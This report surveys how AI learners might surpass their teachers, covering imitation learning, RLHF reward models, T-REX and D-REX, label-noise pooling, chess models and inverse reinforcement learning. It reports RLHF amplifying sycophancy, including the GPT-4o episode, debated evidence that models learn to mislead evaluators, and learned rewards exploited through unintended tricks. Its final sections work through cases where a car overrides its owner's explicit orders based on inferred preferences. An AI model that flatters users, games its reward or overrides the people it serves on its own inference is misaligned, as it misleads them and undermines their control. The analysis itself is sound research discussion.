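# Learners that exceed their teachers: extrapolating human judgement and inferring preferences when supervision runs out

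## Why a teacher's competence seems to limit the learner

Many AI systems learn what to do from people. A programmer who cannot write down a rule for good driving or a helpful answer can still show examples, give instructions, mark answers right or wrong, or pick the better of two attempts, and a learning algorithm turns that material into behaviour. In this report, the teacher is whoever supplies the material (usually a person, but in some experiments a smaller AI model), and the learner is the system trained on it. Training this way works well while the teacher can tell good behaviour from bad, but it seems less reliable once the learner takes on work that the teacher does badly or cannot judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for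 safety or for faithfulness to the request.

Some learners avoid this limit because they do not depend on a teacher's judgement. A program that learns Go by playing has a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. The rules of the game supply this function by determining whether the program won. For most of what people want from AI, nobody can write such a rule. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what a system should aim at in a form that stays right when the system optimizes it. Learning from a teacher is largely an attempt to get round this problem, but it makes the teacher's behaviour or judgement the main evidence of what counts as good.

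### The imitation ceiling

This apparent limit is clearest in imitation learning, where an algorithm adjusts the learner until its actions match a record of what the teacher did in each situation. Training counts every departure from the record as an error, even one that would have been an improvement. If the teacher is a club chess player who regularly overlooks attacks along the diagonals, a perfect copy overlooks them too, and a learner that spots them scores worse in training.

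In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. It can still be useful because a compact network can run faster than a slow planning algorithm and can handle situations that are similar but not identical to the recorded ones. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same researchers argue that a learner cannot surpass a flawed expert without a true reward or some other correcting signal. Their algorithm provides this signal by letting the learner act in its environment and collect rewards, and it relies less on the expert wherever the learner's own experience suggests it can do better. This works in a simulated environment with a known score, but it doesn't help when nobody can specify the score.

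Inferring goals instead of copying actions does not by itself remove the ceiling. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, and the learner then pursues that reward with its own abilities. But *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) points out that most imitation methods either mimic the demonstrator directly or find a reward function under which the demonstrator looks nearly optimal. If an algorithm of the second kind observes a driver who brakes too late, it infers that late braking is desirable. The driver's mistake becomes part of the learner's goal, and a more capable learner will only pursue that goal more effectively.

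### Forms of teaching, and how a learner reads them

Besides giving demonstrations, teachers give orders ("do not go over the water"), attach labels (this answer is correct, this message is spam) and make comparisons (this reply is better than that one). *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a less demanding form, critique, in which a weak model only suggests where a stronger model's answer might need another look.

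Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat most of these kinds of feedback as choices the teacher makes over alternatives. In a comparison the alternatives are the two behaviours on offer, and in a demonstration they are all the behaviours the teacher could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is evidence that standing still is better than whatever the robot was about to do. An order stands for the set of behaviours that would comply with it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that outside explicit comparisons the learner has to guess what the alternatives were, and that a wrong guess distorts what it infers.

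To draw conclusions from a choice, the learner needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. The usual one is that the teacher is noisily rational, choosing better options more often, with mistakes that grow rarer as they grow costlier:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

P(c) is the probability that the teacher chooses option c, r(c) is the reward, or how good that option is by the teacher's own standards, and exp is the exponential function. The sum Σ runs over every available option c′, including c, so that the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how rational the teacher is. At zero the teacher picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of picking the best option approaches certainty. With β at 1, a teacher choosing between two options picks the better one about 52% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1, and about 95% of the time if they differ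 by 3. The learner applies the rule in reverse, giving more credence to reward functions that would have made the observed choices likely and less to the rest.

For comparisons between two options the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form:

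P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, e is the base of natural logarithms, and the sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The scores already include the factor β. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference between scores.

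A reward model is a learned reward function, typically a language model altered to output a single number. Developers fit it by collecting pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and adjusting the model to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. A second stage then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The procedure has no term for whether the chosen response was correct.

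### What a learner gets from approval

Suppose that 60% of evaluators, shown a flattering falsehood and an accurate correction, prefer the falsehood. The score difference that best fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the falsehood. A million more comparisons from the same evaluators would only make that estimate more precise.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how evaluators' preferences affect sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They show that if evaluators consistently favour agreement, this bias passes into the reward even with unlimited comparison data. Optimization then makes agreement more common if, among the responses the untrained assistant would give, the agreeing ones tend to earn more reward. To measure the bias in existing public reward models, they took factual questions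 in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and had the models score them. Agreement earned more on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sycophancy rose as they selected the highest-scoring response from a larger number of samples. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure reduced it. Optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the evaluators' preferences, as captured in the reward, favour agreement or the truth.

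A deployed product has shown the same pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this, in an early assessment, to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests with a small group of users had gone well before the release, as one would expect if the fault lay in what users approve of.

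The experimental evidence for a stronger claim, that RLHF teaches models to mislead their evaluators, is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups while correctness barely changed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code. They found that in the reading-comprehension task, the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and the model in training saw so little of it that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they re-ran one set-up with the full story and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing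 for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result undercuts the idea that models follow this incentive even when they could easily succeed honestly.

### Random and systematic error

How strictly a teacher's competence limits the learner depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. For example, a teacher might answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If the errors are random, so that each new answer to any question has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. A learner that trains on many such answers and gives the most likely one will be far more accurate than its teacher, without any special method. If the teacher instead always gets the same 40% of questions wrong, the majority will be wrong on exactly those questions, however many answers the learner sees. Errors like these, which are predictable in one direction,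 are called systematic. A learner that imitates its teacher can average away the random errors if it has plenty of data, so its maximum accuracy can be well above the teacher's measured accuracy.

Much human error is systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes people are rational apart from random errors can predict this person's behaviour very well and still conclude that the person values smoking. The paper also simulates someone who ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A model that makes no allowance for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. From the same evidence, a model that allows for people abandoning their plans when a treat is close by infers that the person more likely prefers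 the café, though it gives this only a 59% probability and relies on an assumption about how people go wrong.

Weak AI models also make systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues observe that errors in their weak models' labels depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct than noise spread evenly over the data.

### What it would mean to exceed the teacher

A teacher can fall short because they lack skill, lack information, or have unsettled values, and "doing better than the teacher" means something different in each case.

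What it means to exceed a teacher is clearest for skill. A club player who teaches a game wants to win and can recognise a win, so a learner exceeds the player by winning more often.

A teacher may also lack information. In another of Evans and colleagues' simulated cases, someone sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. A learner that knows about the closure serves this person best by going somewhere else, even though that departs from what the person did and perhaps from what they ordered. The learner succeeds if it does what the teacher would have chosen had they known. This is often easy to check afterwards by telling the teacher the missing facts, but harder when the teacher could not understand them.

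Preferences are harder to infer when people are still discovering their own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best available choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can stay close to the best option by copying the viewer's last choice as a recommendation. This guarantees only that the observer's total losses are at most slightly above the viewer's own, and no method can guarantee to recover how much the viewer likes the other options. If the viewer instead follows the noisily rational rule, with estimates of their own taste that converge on the truth, the frequencies of their choices reveal how much they like every option.

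Both results assume that the teacher already has a fixed taste. Some people have no settled view on a career or a moral question, and the view they eventually form may depend on what they encounter, including the learner's suggestions. A learner might predict what such a teacher will conclude, or help them deliberate, but it can't be more accurate than the teacher when there is not yet a right answer to compare them against.

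### Measuring the gain

Where correct answers do exist, Burns and colleagues supply a measure. They train a weak model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then train a stronger model, the student, on those labels, and train another copy of the stronger model on correct labels to see what it could have achieved. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

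where each term is a score on the same test, such as accuracy. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 that the teacher's errors cost it nothing. A student that falls below its teacher gets a negative value. The ratio conceals the size of the gap, since scores of 60%, 61.5% and 62% also give 0.75. And computing it takes correct labels, which are missing in the situation that motivates the research, so weak-to-strong experiments of this kind stand in for that situation without reproducing it.

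One proposal for overcoming this limit is to have the learner extend the pattern in the teacher's good judgements to cases the teacher would get wrong. Another is to model the teacher's mistakes, use that model to infer what the teacher wants, and pursue it more competently than the teacher can. Researchers have also proposed that the learner use evidence to learn what feedback means, including when to take an order, a label or a comparison at face value. Critics reply that each proposal moves the specification problem without solving it, because someone must still say which pattern, which mistakes or which reading is the right one. For preferences inferred from behaviour, they can cite a no-free-lunch theorem in support.

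## The case for extrapolating from the teacher's judgements

A teacher's judgements contain mistakes but follow a pattern, and a learner that picks up the pattern may apply it better than the teacher. There are three main reasons to expect this. People can often recognize good work they could not produce. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel when a learner pools many judgements. A learner with broad earlier training may already have the concept the teacher has in mind, in which case the teacher only has to identify it.

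### Recognizing work one could not produce

Most people can see whether a gymnast landed a backflip, though few can do one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap between judging and producing to search, because producing something means finding it among a vast number of possibilities, while judging it means looking at one candidate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists several forms of the gap. Picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it, solutions to many computational problems seem far easier to check than to find, and readers who could never write like Shakespeare can tell that he wrote well.

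In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that achieves it. A teacher can only demonstrate actions they are able to find, but if they judge outcomes instead, the learner has to work out how to achieve them and may find better actions. Leike and colleagues note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it. They argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the teacher also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

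A rough calculation shows how much it can help to recognise good attempts. Suppose one in ten of a learner's attempts is good. A judge who never errs and looks at 20 attempts will find at least one good one about 88% of the time. If the judge instead approves 80% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, then 31% of the approved attempts are good, which is three times the original rate but still a minority. *Rubric Curriculum RL* likewise notes that selecting with an approximate judgement raises the expected quality of the output but doesn't guarantee that any single result is good.

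In the classic demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody had a reward function for this task, and a person would struggle to demonstrate it with such a body. Their program showed a person two clips of the robot's movements, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. It fitted a reward model to the answers, trained the robot to earn more of that reward, and drew new clips from the improved behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. On standard simulated robot tasks, with the true score hidden from the learner, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to the results of training on that score.

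The gap between recognition and production is less dependable when judging takes expertise. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking each step of 200 solutions that AI models had written to recent Olympiad-level problems. The researchers then tested 29 models as markers. Claude Sonnet 4 had written only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but it scored 78% at judging whole solutions. This measure averages accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing scores 50%. Weaker models approved almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 54% on individual steps, which leaves a learner very little to extrapolate from.

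The teacher's task also has to remain one of recognising good answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a criterion to an answer takes judgement, whereas writing the criterion down means generating it from scratch, which is as hard as generation usually is. This is a reason for teachers to judge particular cases and let the learner find the rule behind their verdicts.

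### T-REX: learning from ranked failures

In the backflip experiment, the person kept judging as the robot improved, so the comparisons eventually covered good attempts as well as poor ones. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and got worse, sometimes strange results. In the video game Pong, some learners avoided losing points but did not try to score, which produced endless rallies.

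A more ambitious proposal is to learn from judgements of poor work alone. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced an algorithm for this called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). It starts from a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and training adjusts the network until better demonstrations have higher total rewards than worse ones. The loss is the same as for reward models, with these totals in place of the scores. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so the algorithm cuts the demonstrations into short segments and compares thousands of those instead. Finally, a reinforcement learning program practises the task to maximize the learned reward, with no further help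 from the teacher.

The ranking lets the learner go further than the demonstrations. Suppose three clumsy attempts take a walking robot two, four and six metres. A learner using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstrations as close to ideal, may infer that the goal is to walk about that far. A reward that explains the ranking has to rise with distance, at least up to six metres, and a learner that continues the trend will walk as far as it can. But a reward that peaks at six metres and falls afterwards explains the ranking equally well. Whether the learner continues the trend depends on which explanations it tends to prefer. It should do so only if the teacher wanted the robot to walk as far as possible.

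Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and, in the main experiments, ranked them by true score. In three tasks, a robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator had to run forward as fast as possible. T-REX ran much farther than the best demonstration with the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots, at every level of demonstration quality tested. With the Ant robot, it fell short of the demonstrator when it learned from the better of two sets of demonstrations. On Atari video games, with the score hidden from the reward network, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games out of eight and more than doubled its score in four.

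T-REX's largest gain, from 800 to over 32,000 in Q\*bert, is weak evidence that it had inferred the aim of the game, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The program had found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for making an enemy jump off the edge of the board. In Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong the learned reward favoured longer games, much like the rallies that Christiano and colleagues had seen. Beam Rider, Breakout and Enduro are better evidence, because the learned reward predicted true scores well in those games, even for play far better than any demonstration.

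T-REX also worked with rankings from people, though less well. Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare pairs of the Atari demonstrations and kept the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels agreed with the true scores in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

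### D-REX: rankings without a judge

Someone still has to rank the demonstrations for T-REX. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* removes that step with an algorithm called D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). D-REX trains an ordinary imitator on unranked demonstrations, then deliberately makes it play worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. The Atari experiments used five levels of noise, from 2% to 100% random actions, with 20 recorded runs at each level. D-REX ranks the runs from least to most noisy, on the assumption that more noise means worse play, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

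Adding noise to the clone's actions can show what the teacher was trying to achieve. If a robot covers less ground as its actions become more random, covering ground is probably part of the goal. Anything equally common at every noise level is probably irrelevant. This works only if the clone is clearly better than random behaviour. In tests on the two robots and seven games, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

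D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It learned Hopper and HalfCheetah from a single demonstration each, and beat the demonstration's score by 77% in Hopper and 418% in HalfCheetah. The table gives the Atari scores for both algorithms, which learned from different demonstrations. Each learner's score is an average over repeated trials for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
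|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Random noise disrupts a teacher's good and bad habits alike. If a driver always brakes too late, the noisier runs will contain less late braking and will also rank lower, because everything else about them is worse. D-REX could then count late braking as something the driver values. The method separates purposeful behaviour from random behaviour, and it treats a systematic error as purposeful.

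The D-REX researchers also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

J(best) − J(teacher) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the total reward a behaviour earns by the teacher's true standard, with each step counting γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. J(best) is the highest achievable total, and J(teacher) is the average total over the demonstrations. The term e is the largest gap between the learned reward and the true reward in any situation. The theorem treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation, and d is the largest difference between the learner's behaviour and ideal behaviour in how much of any one feature they accumulate.

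The teacher has to fall short of the best possible performance by more than the learner's own errors could lower its score. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, so a perfect run totals 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, and d is negligible, the errors could lower the learner's score by up to 10 points, and the learner is sure to beat any teacher who averages below 90. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.5 in even one situation, the possible loss is 100 points and the theorem gives no guarantee.

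This condition is demanding because the learned reward must be accurate everywhere, including in situations that no demonstration reached. Nobody can confirm that accuracy without knowing the true reward. The guarantee also covers only the average demonstration, not the best one. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a learner can succeed without meeting it.

Rankings help to meet it because they rule out reward functions that demonstrations alone would allow. In an idealized case where each comparison cuts the remaining candidates at random, the same theory implies that seven comparisons would remove 99% of them. But comparisons between poor demonstrations are not random cuts, and they may leave open the question that matters, how the reward behaves beyond the best demonstration.

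### Pooling scattered errors

T-REX tolerated wrong rankings partly because its training averaged over many rankings. Averaging can also make a learner better than a teacher whose performance is always at the same level.

Imagine a teacher who sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail and is right 70% of the time, with errors that are independent from one message to the next. The learner treats nine of the messages as alike, and all nine are in fact spam. Because the learner will give all of them the same label, it does best in training by adopting whichever label the teacher used most often. The chance that at least five of the nine labels are right is

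Σ C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90

where the sum runs over k from 5 to 9, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are the right ones. So the learner is right about some 90% of such groups, having seen only labels that are 70% accurate. With 25 messages in a group, the figure is 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying theorem in 1785, with juries in mind. It works against the learner when the teacher is wrong more often than right: if only 40% of labels on some kind of message are correct, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time.

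Neural networks pool labels like this in ordinary training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits from data in which every correctly labelled image came with 100 randomly labelled ones. About 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with about 10 by pure chance, yet the best network read more than 90% of new images correctly. When the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others among the labels, the networks still performed well as long as the correct digit was slightly more common than any wrong one. In all of these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed, so they don't cover a human labeller who misreads one particular style of 7 every time.

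Pooling fails when a teacher has a consistent bias. Suppose the teacher compares pairs of answers and always picks the longer one, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. This teacher is also right 70% of the time, but the errors fall on every pair where the shorter answer is better, so pooling those pairs corrects none of the errors. A learner that sorts pairs by length is following the teacher's rule, so it is right 70% of the time too.

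Which cases count as alike, however, depends on the learner. Suppose the answer with the sounder argument is always better, and another learner cannot detect length and groups the pairs by soundness instead. The longer answer is also the sounder one in 70% of these pairs, so the teacher chooses the sounder answer 70% of the time, and the majority choice is right. To this learner, the teacher's bias looks like random noise. But a learner that can detect both features has good reason to use length, because length predicts the teacher's choices perfectly and soundness predicts only 70% of them.

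*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a simple example of the same dependence. A crude rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier trained on these labels that only counts words can put all its weight on those two. It then repeats the rule's mistakes and has to guess about every other text. A classifier that uses SentenceBERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, corrects some of the rule's mistakes and does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

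Their theory explains the difference in terms of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the teacher mislabels a text but labels many of its neighbours correctly, a learner that tends to treat neighbours alike cannot copy the mistake without getting the neighbours wrong too. Overriding the mistake therefore gives it a lower training error. The argument requires the teacher to be right more than half the time within each class, and mislabelled texts to have correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues show that one can, in principle, test the second requirement on a finite sample, and they found some support for it in limited experiments. For the teacher who favours length, the outcome depends on whether length affects which cases the learner treats as close. If it does, the neighbours of mislabelled texts may be mostly mislabelled too.

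### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Chess gives a direct test of pooling because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They then rated each model through 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

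The first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from, but only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. Each model assigns a probability to every possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses from those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

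Zhang and colleagues proved that this matters in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Training then makes the model's probabilities match the average of the players'. If the model picks moves in those proportions, its expected result is the players' average, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the most popular move. If 40% of players would find the best move in a position and the others divide evenly among three blunders, the model blunders 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and hardly ever near zero. At a sufficiently low temperature, the model beats every individual player exactly when the most popular moves earn more, on average, than the best player does.

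The gains were concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player plays reasonably until making one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

The third model did not surpass its 1500-rated teachers. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not differ from a 2000-rated player in the same way. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the study compared only three rating limits. It matches the theory, because a vote cannot correct a weakness that most of the voters share. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing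 errors in this way is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined other ways an imitator could surpass its sources. The team invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts was right more than 80% of the time. The correct answer did not need majority support because the wrong answers were scattered across many alternatives.

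Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, which voting preserves. Their second route avoids this problem if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't, because a common misconception can then be a minority view in the training text. Even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, a model trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, as long as they mostly kept to what they knew.

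The third route is to answer questions that no single expert could, by combining a fact from one expert with a fact from another. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. Letting it write out the intermediate fact raised its accuracy to over 60%. This goes beyond voting because no expert knew the answer, though every piece of it was in the training text.

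### Pointing to a concept the learner already has

The last argument depends less on the quality of the teacher's labels than on what the learner already knows. If the learner has the right concept, the labels only have to distinguish it from the learner's other concepts.

This can take only a few hundred labels. Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate concepts, each of which gives a yes or no for any case, and one of them is what the teacher means. The teacher labels cases with 70% accuracy and independent errors. The right concept will agree with about 70% of the labels, and a concept unrelated to it with about 50%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random variation, shows that about 600 labels give the right concept at least a 99% chance of matching best. The learner can then apply that concept as accurately as its own abilities allow, even though the teacher is only 70% accurate.

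A learner could acquire such concepts from people who never had them. An online essay, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without discovering the law behind them. An AI trained to predict each entry in his journal would do better if it worked out how planets move, as Johannes Kepler later did from the same data. The essay concludes that training an AI to predict human writing does not, in principle, limit it to the writers' level. It also cites studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so good prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the deeper concept. Brahe's journal is also a favourable case because the position of Mars determined what he wrote, whereas a model trained to predict people's opinions would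 be rewarded for learning what they believe, including their mistakes.

Recent work on chess provides evidence that a model can contain information its behaviour doesn't show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. They then tested whether simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting, so the information was present even when the model was imitating a player who would have overlooked it.

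Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the model's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and holds about 8% of its parameters. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they retrained the layer using only the model's internal activity at the highest rating setting. However, they trained a separate layer for each concept, and each layer lost much of its benefit on positions that involved other concepts.

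This supports the first half of the argument, that a small adjustment can bring out an ability that a model does not show in its behaviour. It gives less support to the second half, that a weak teacher could make the adjustment, because the retraining used correct moves as its targets and Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones.

The calculation with 1,000 concepts also assumed that the wrong candidates were unrelated to the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher favours length and one of the candidates is "the longer answer", that concept will match every label, while the right concept will match only 70% of them. "Whatever this teacher would say" would also match every label, and a capable learner might well have that concept. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues test which kind of concept a stronger model adopts when its only labels come from a weaker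 one.

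## The case for inferring what the teacher wants behind the mistakes

A learner can treat a teacher's behaviour as imperfect evidence of what the teacher wants, rather than copy it. If it identifies the teacher's aims, it has no reason to repeat mistakes that work against them.

The usual method for inferring what a teacher wants is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to act on. They argued that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a rule for every situation. For example, the reward function "get there quickly without hitting anyone" also applies on roads where nobody has watched the driver. To improve on the driver, however,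 the learner needs an error model, an assumption about how the teacher's behaviour departs from what the teacher wants.

### When to override an order

Suppose the owner of a self-driving car prefers either safety or speed, and the car starts by treating the two as equally likely. Before each trip the owner orders one or the other. The order matches the owner's real preference 80% of the time, with independent errors. An order for safety is therefore four times as likely to come from an owner who prefers safety as from one who prefers speed, so it multiplies the odds of safety by four. An order for speed divides them by four. After three orders for safety and then one for speed, the odds are

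1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16 to 1 for safety

which is a probability of about 94%. The car should drive safely on the fourth trip, even though the owner has just asked for speed.

The car has no reason to override either of the first two orders. After one order, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is correct, and a contrary second order only brings them back to even. The car can first have reason to override on the third trip, if the first two orders both contradict the third. This happens 16% of the time. In 12.8% of all cases the car corrects a mistake, and in 3.2% it overrides a correct order because the first two were wrong. It therefore does what the owner wants 89.6% of the time on the third trip and about 99% by the eleventh, while a car that always obeys stays at 80%.

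This reasoning assumes that the owner's preference never changes. But perhaps the owner asked for speed because they were late for a train. Suppose the car also considers a third hypothesis, that the owner wants speed when late and safety otherwise, and starts by giving all three the same probability. If the owner was late only for the fourth trip, the odds between this hypothesis, "always safety" and "always speed" are 64 to 16 to 1. The probability that the owner wants speed on this trip is 80%, so the car should obey. A car that never considered the third hypothesis would be 94% confident that the owner wanted safety, and would disobey.

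### The tradeoff between obedience and performance

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They note that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Their model is a supervision POMDP, a version of the partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard way to describe decisions that depend on hidden facts. A human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it chooses. The reward for action a in situation s is

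R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists features of the action, such as its speed and its risk of a collision, and θ lists the weight the human gives each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The robot has to infer θ from the orders. For most of the analysis, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect which situation comes next, so it gains nothing by experimenting.

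They measure the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They also define its autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)]

E is the average over everything that could happen, so Δ is how much more reward the human can expect than with a robot that always obeys. If driving in the style the owner wants is worth 1 and the other style is worth 0, the car in the two-hypothesis example has an obedience of 84% and an autonomy advantage of 0.096 on the third trip. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

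Theorem 1 shows that the best possible robot, which takes the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far, never has a negative autonomy advantage. The proof uses the fact that the reward is a weighted sum, so the robot needs only the probability-weighted average of the possible values of θ to find an action's expected reward. The robot compares all the actions, including the ordered one, and takes the best, so its choice cannot have a lower expected reward than the ordered action. The advantage is zero throughout only if the robot always obeys.

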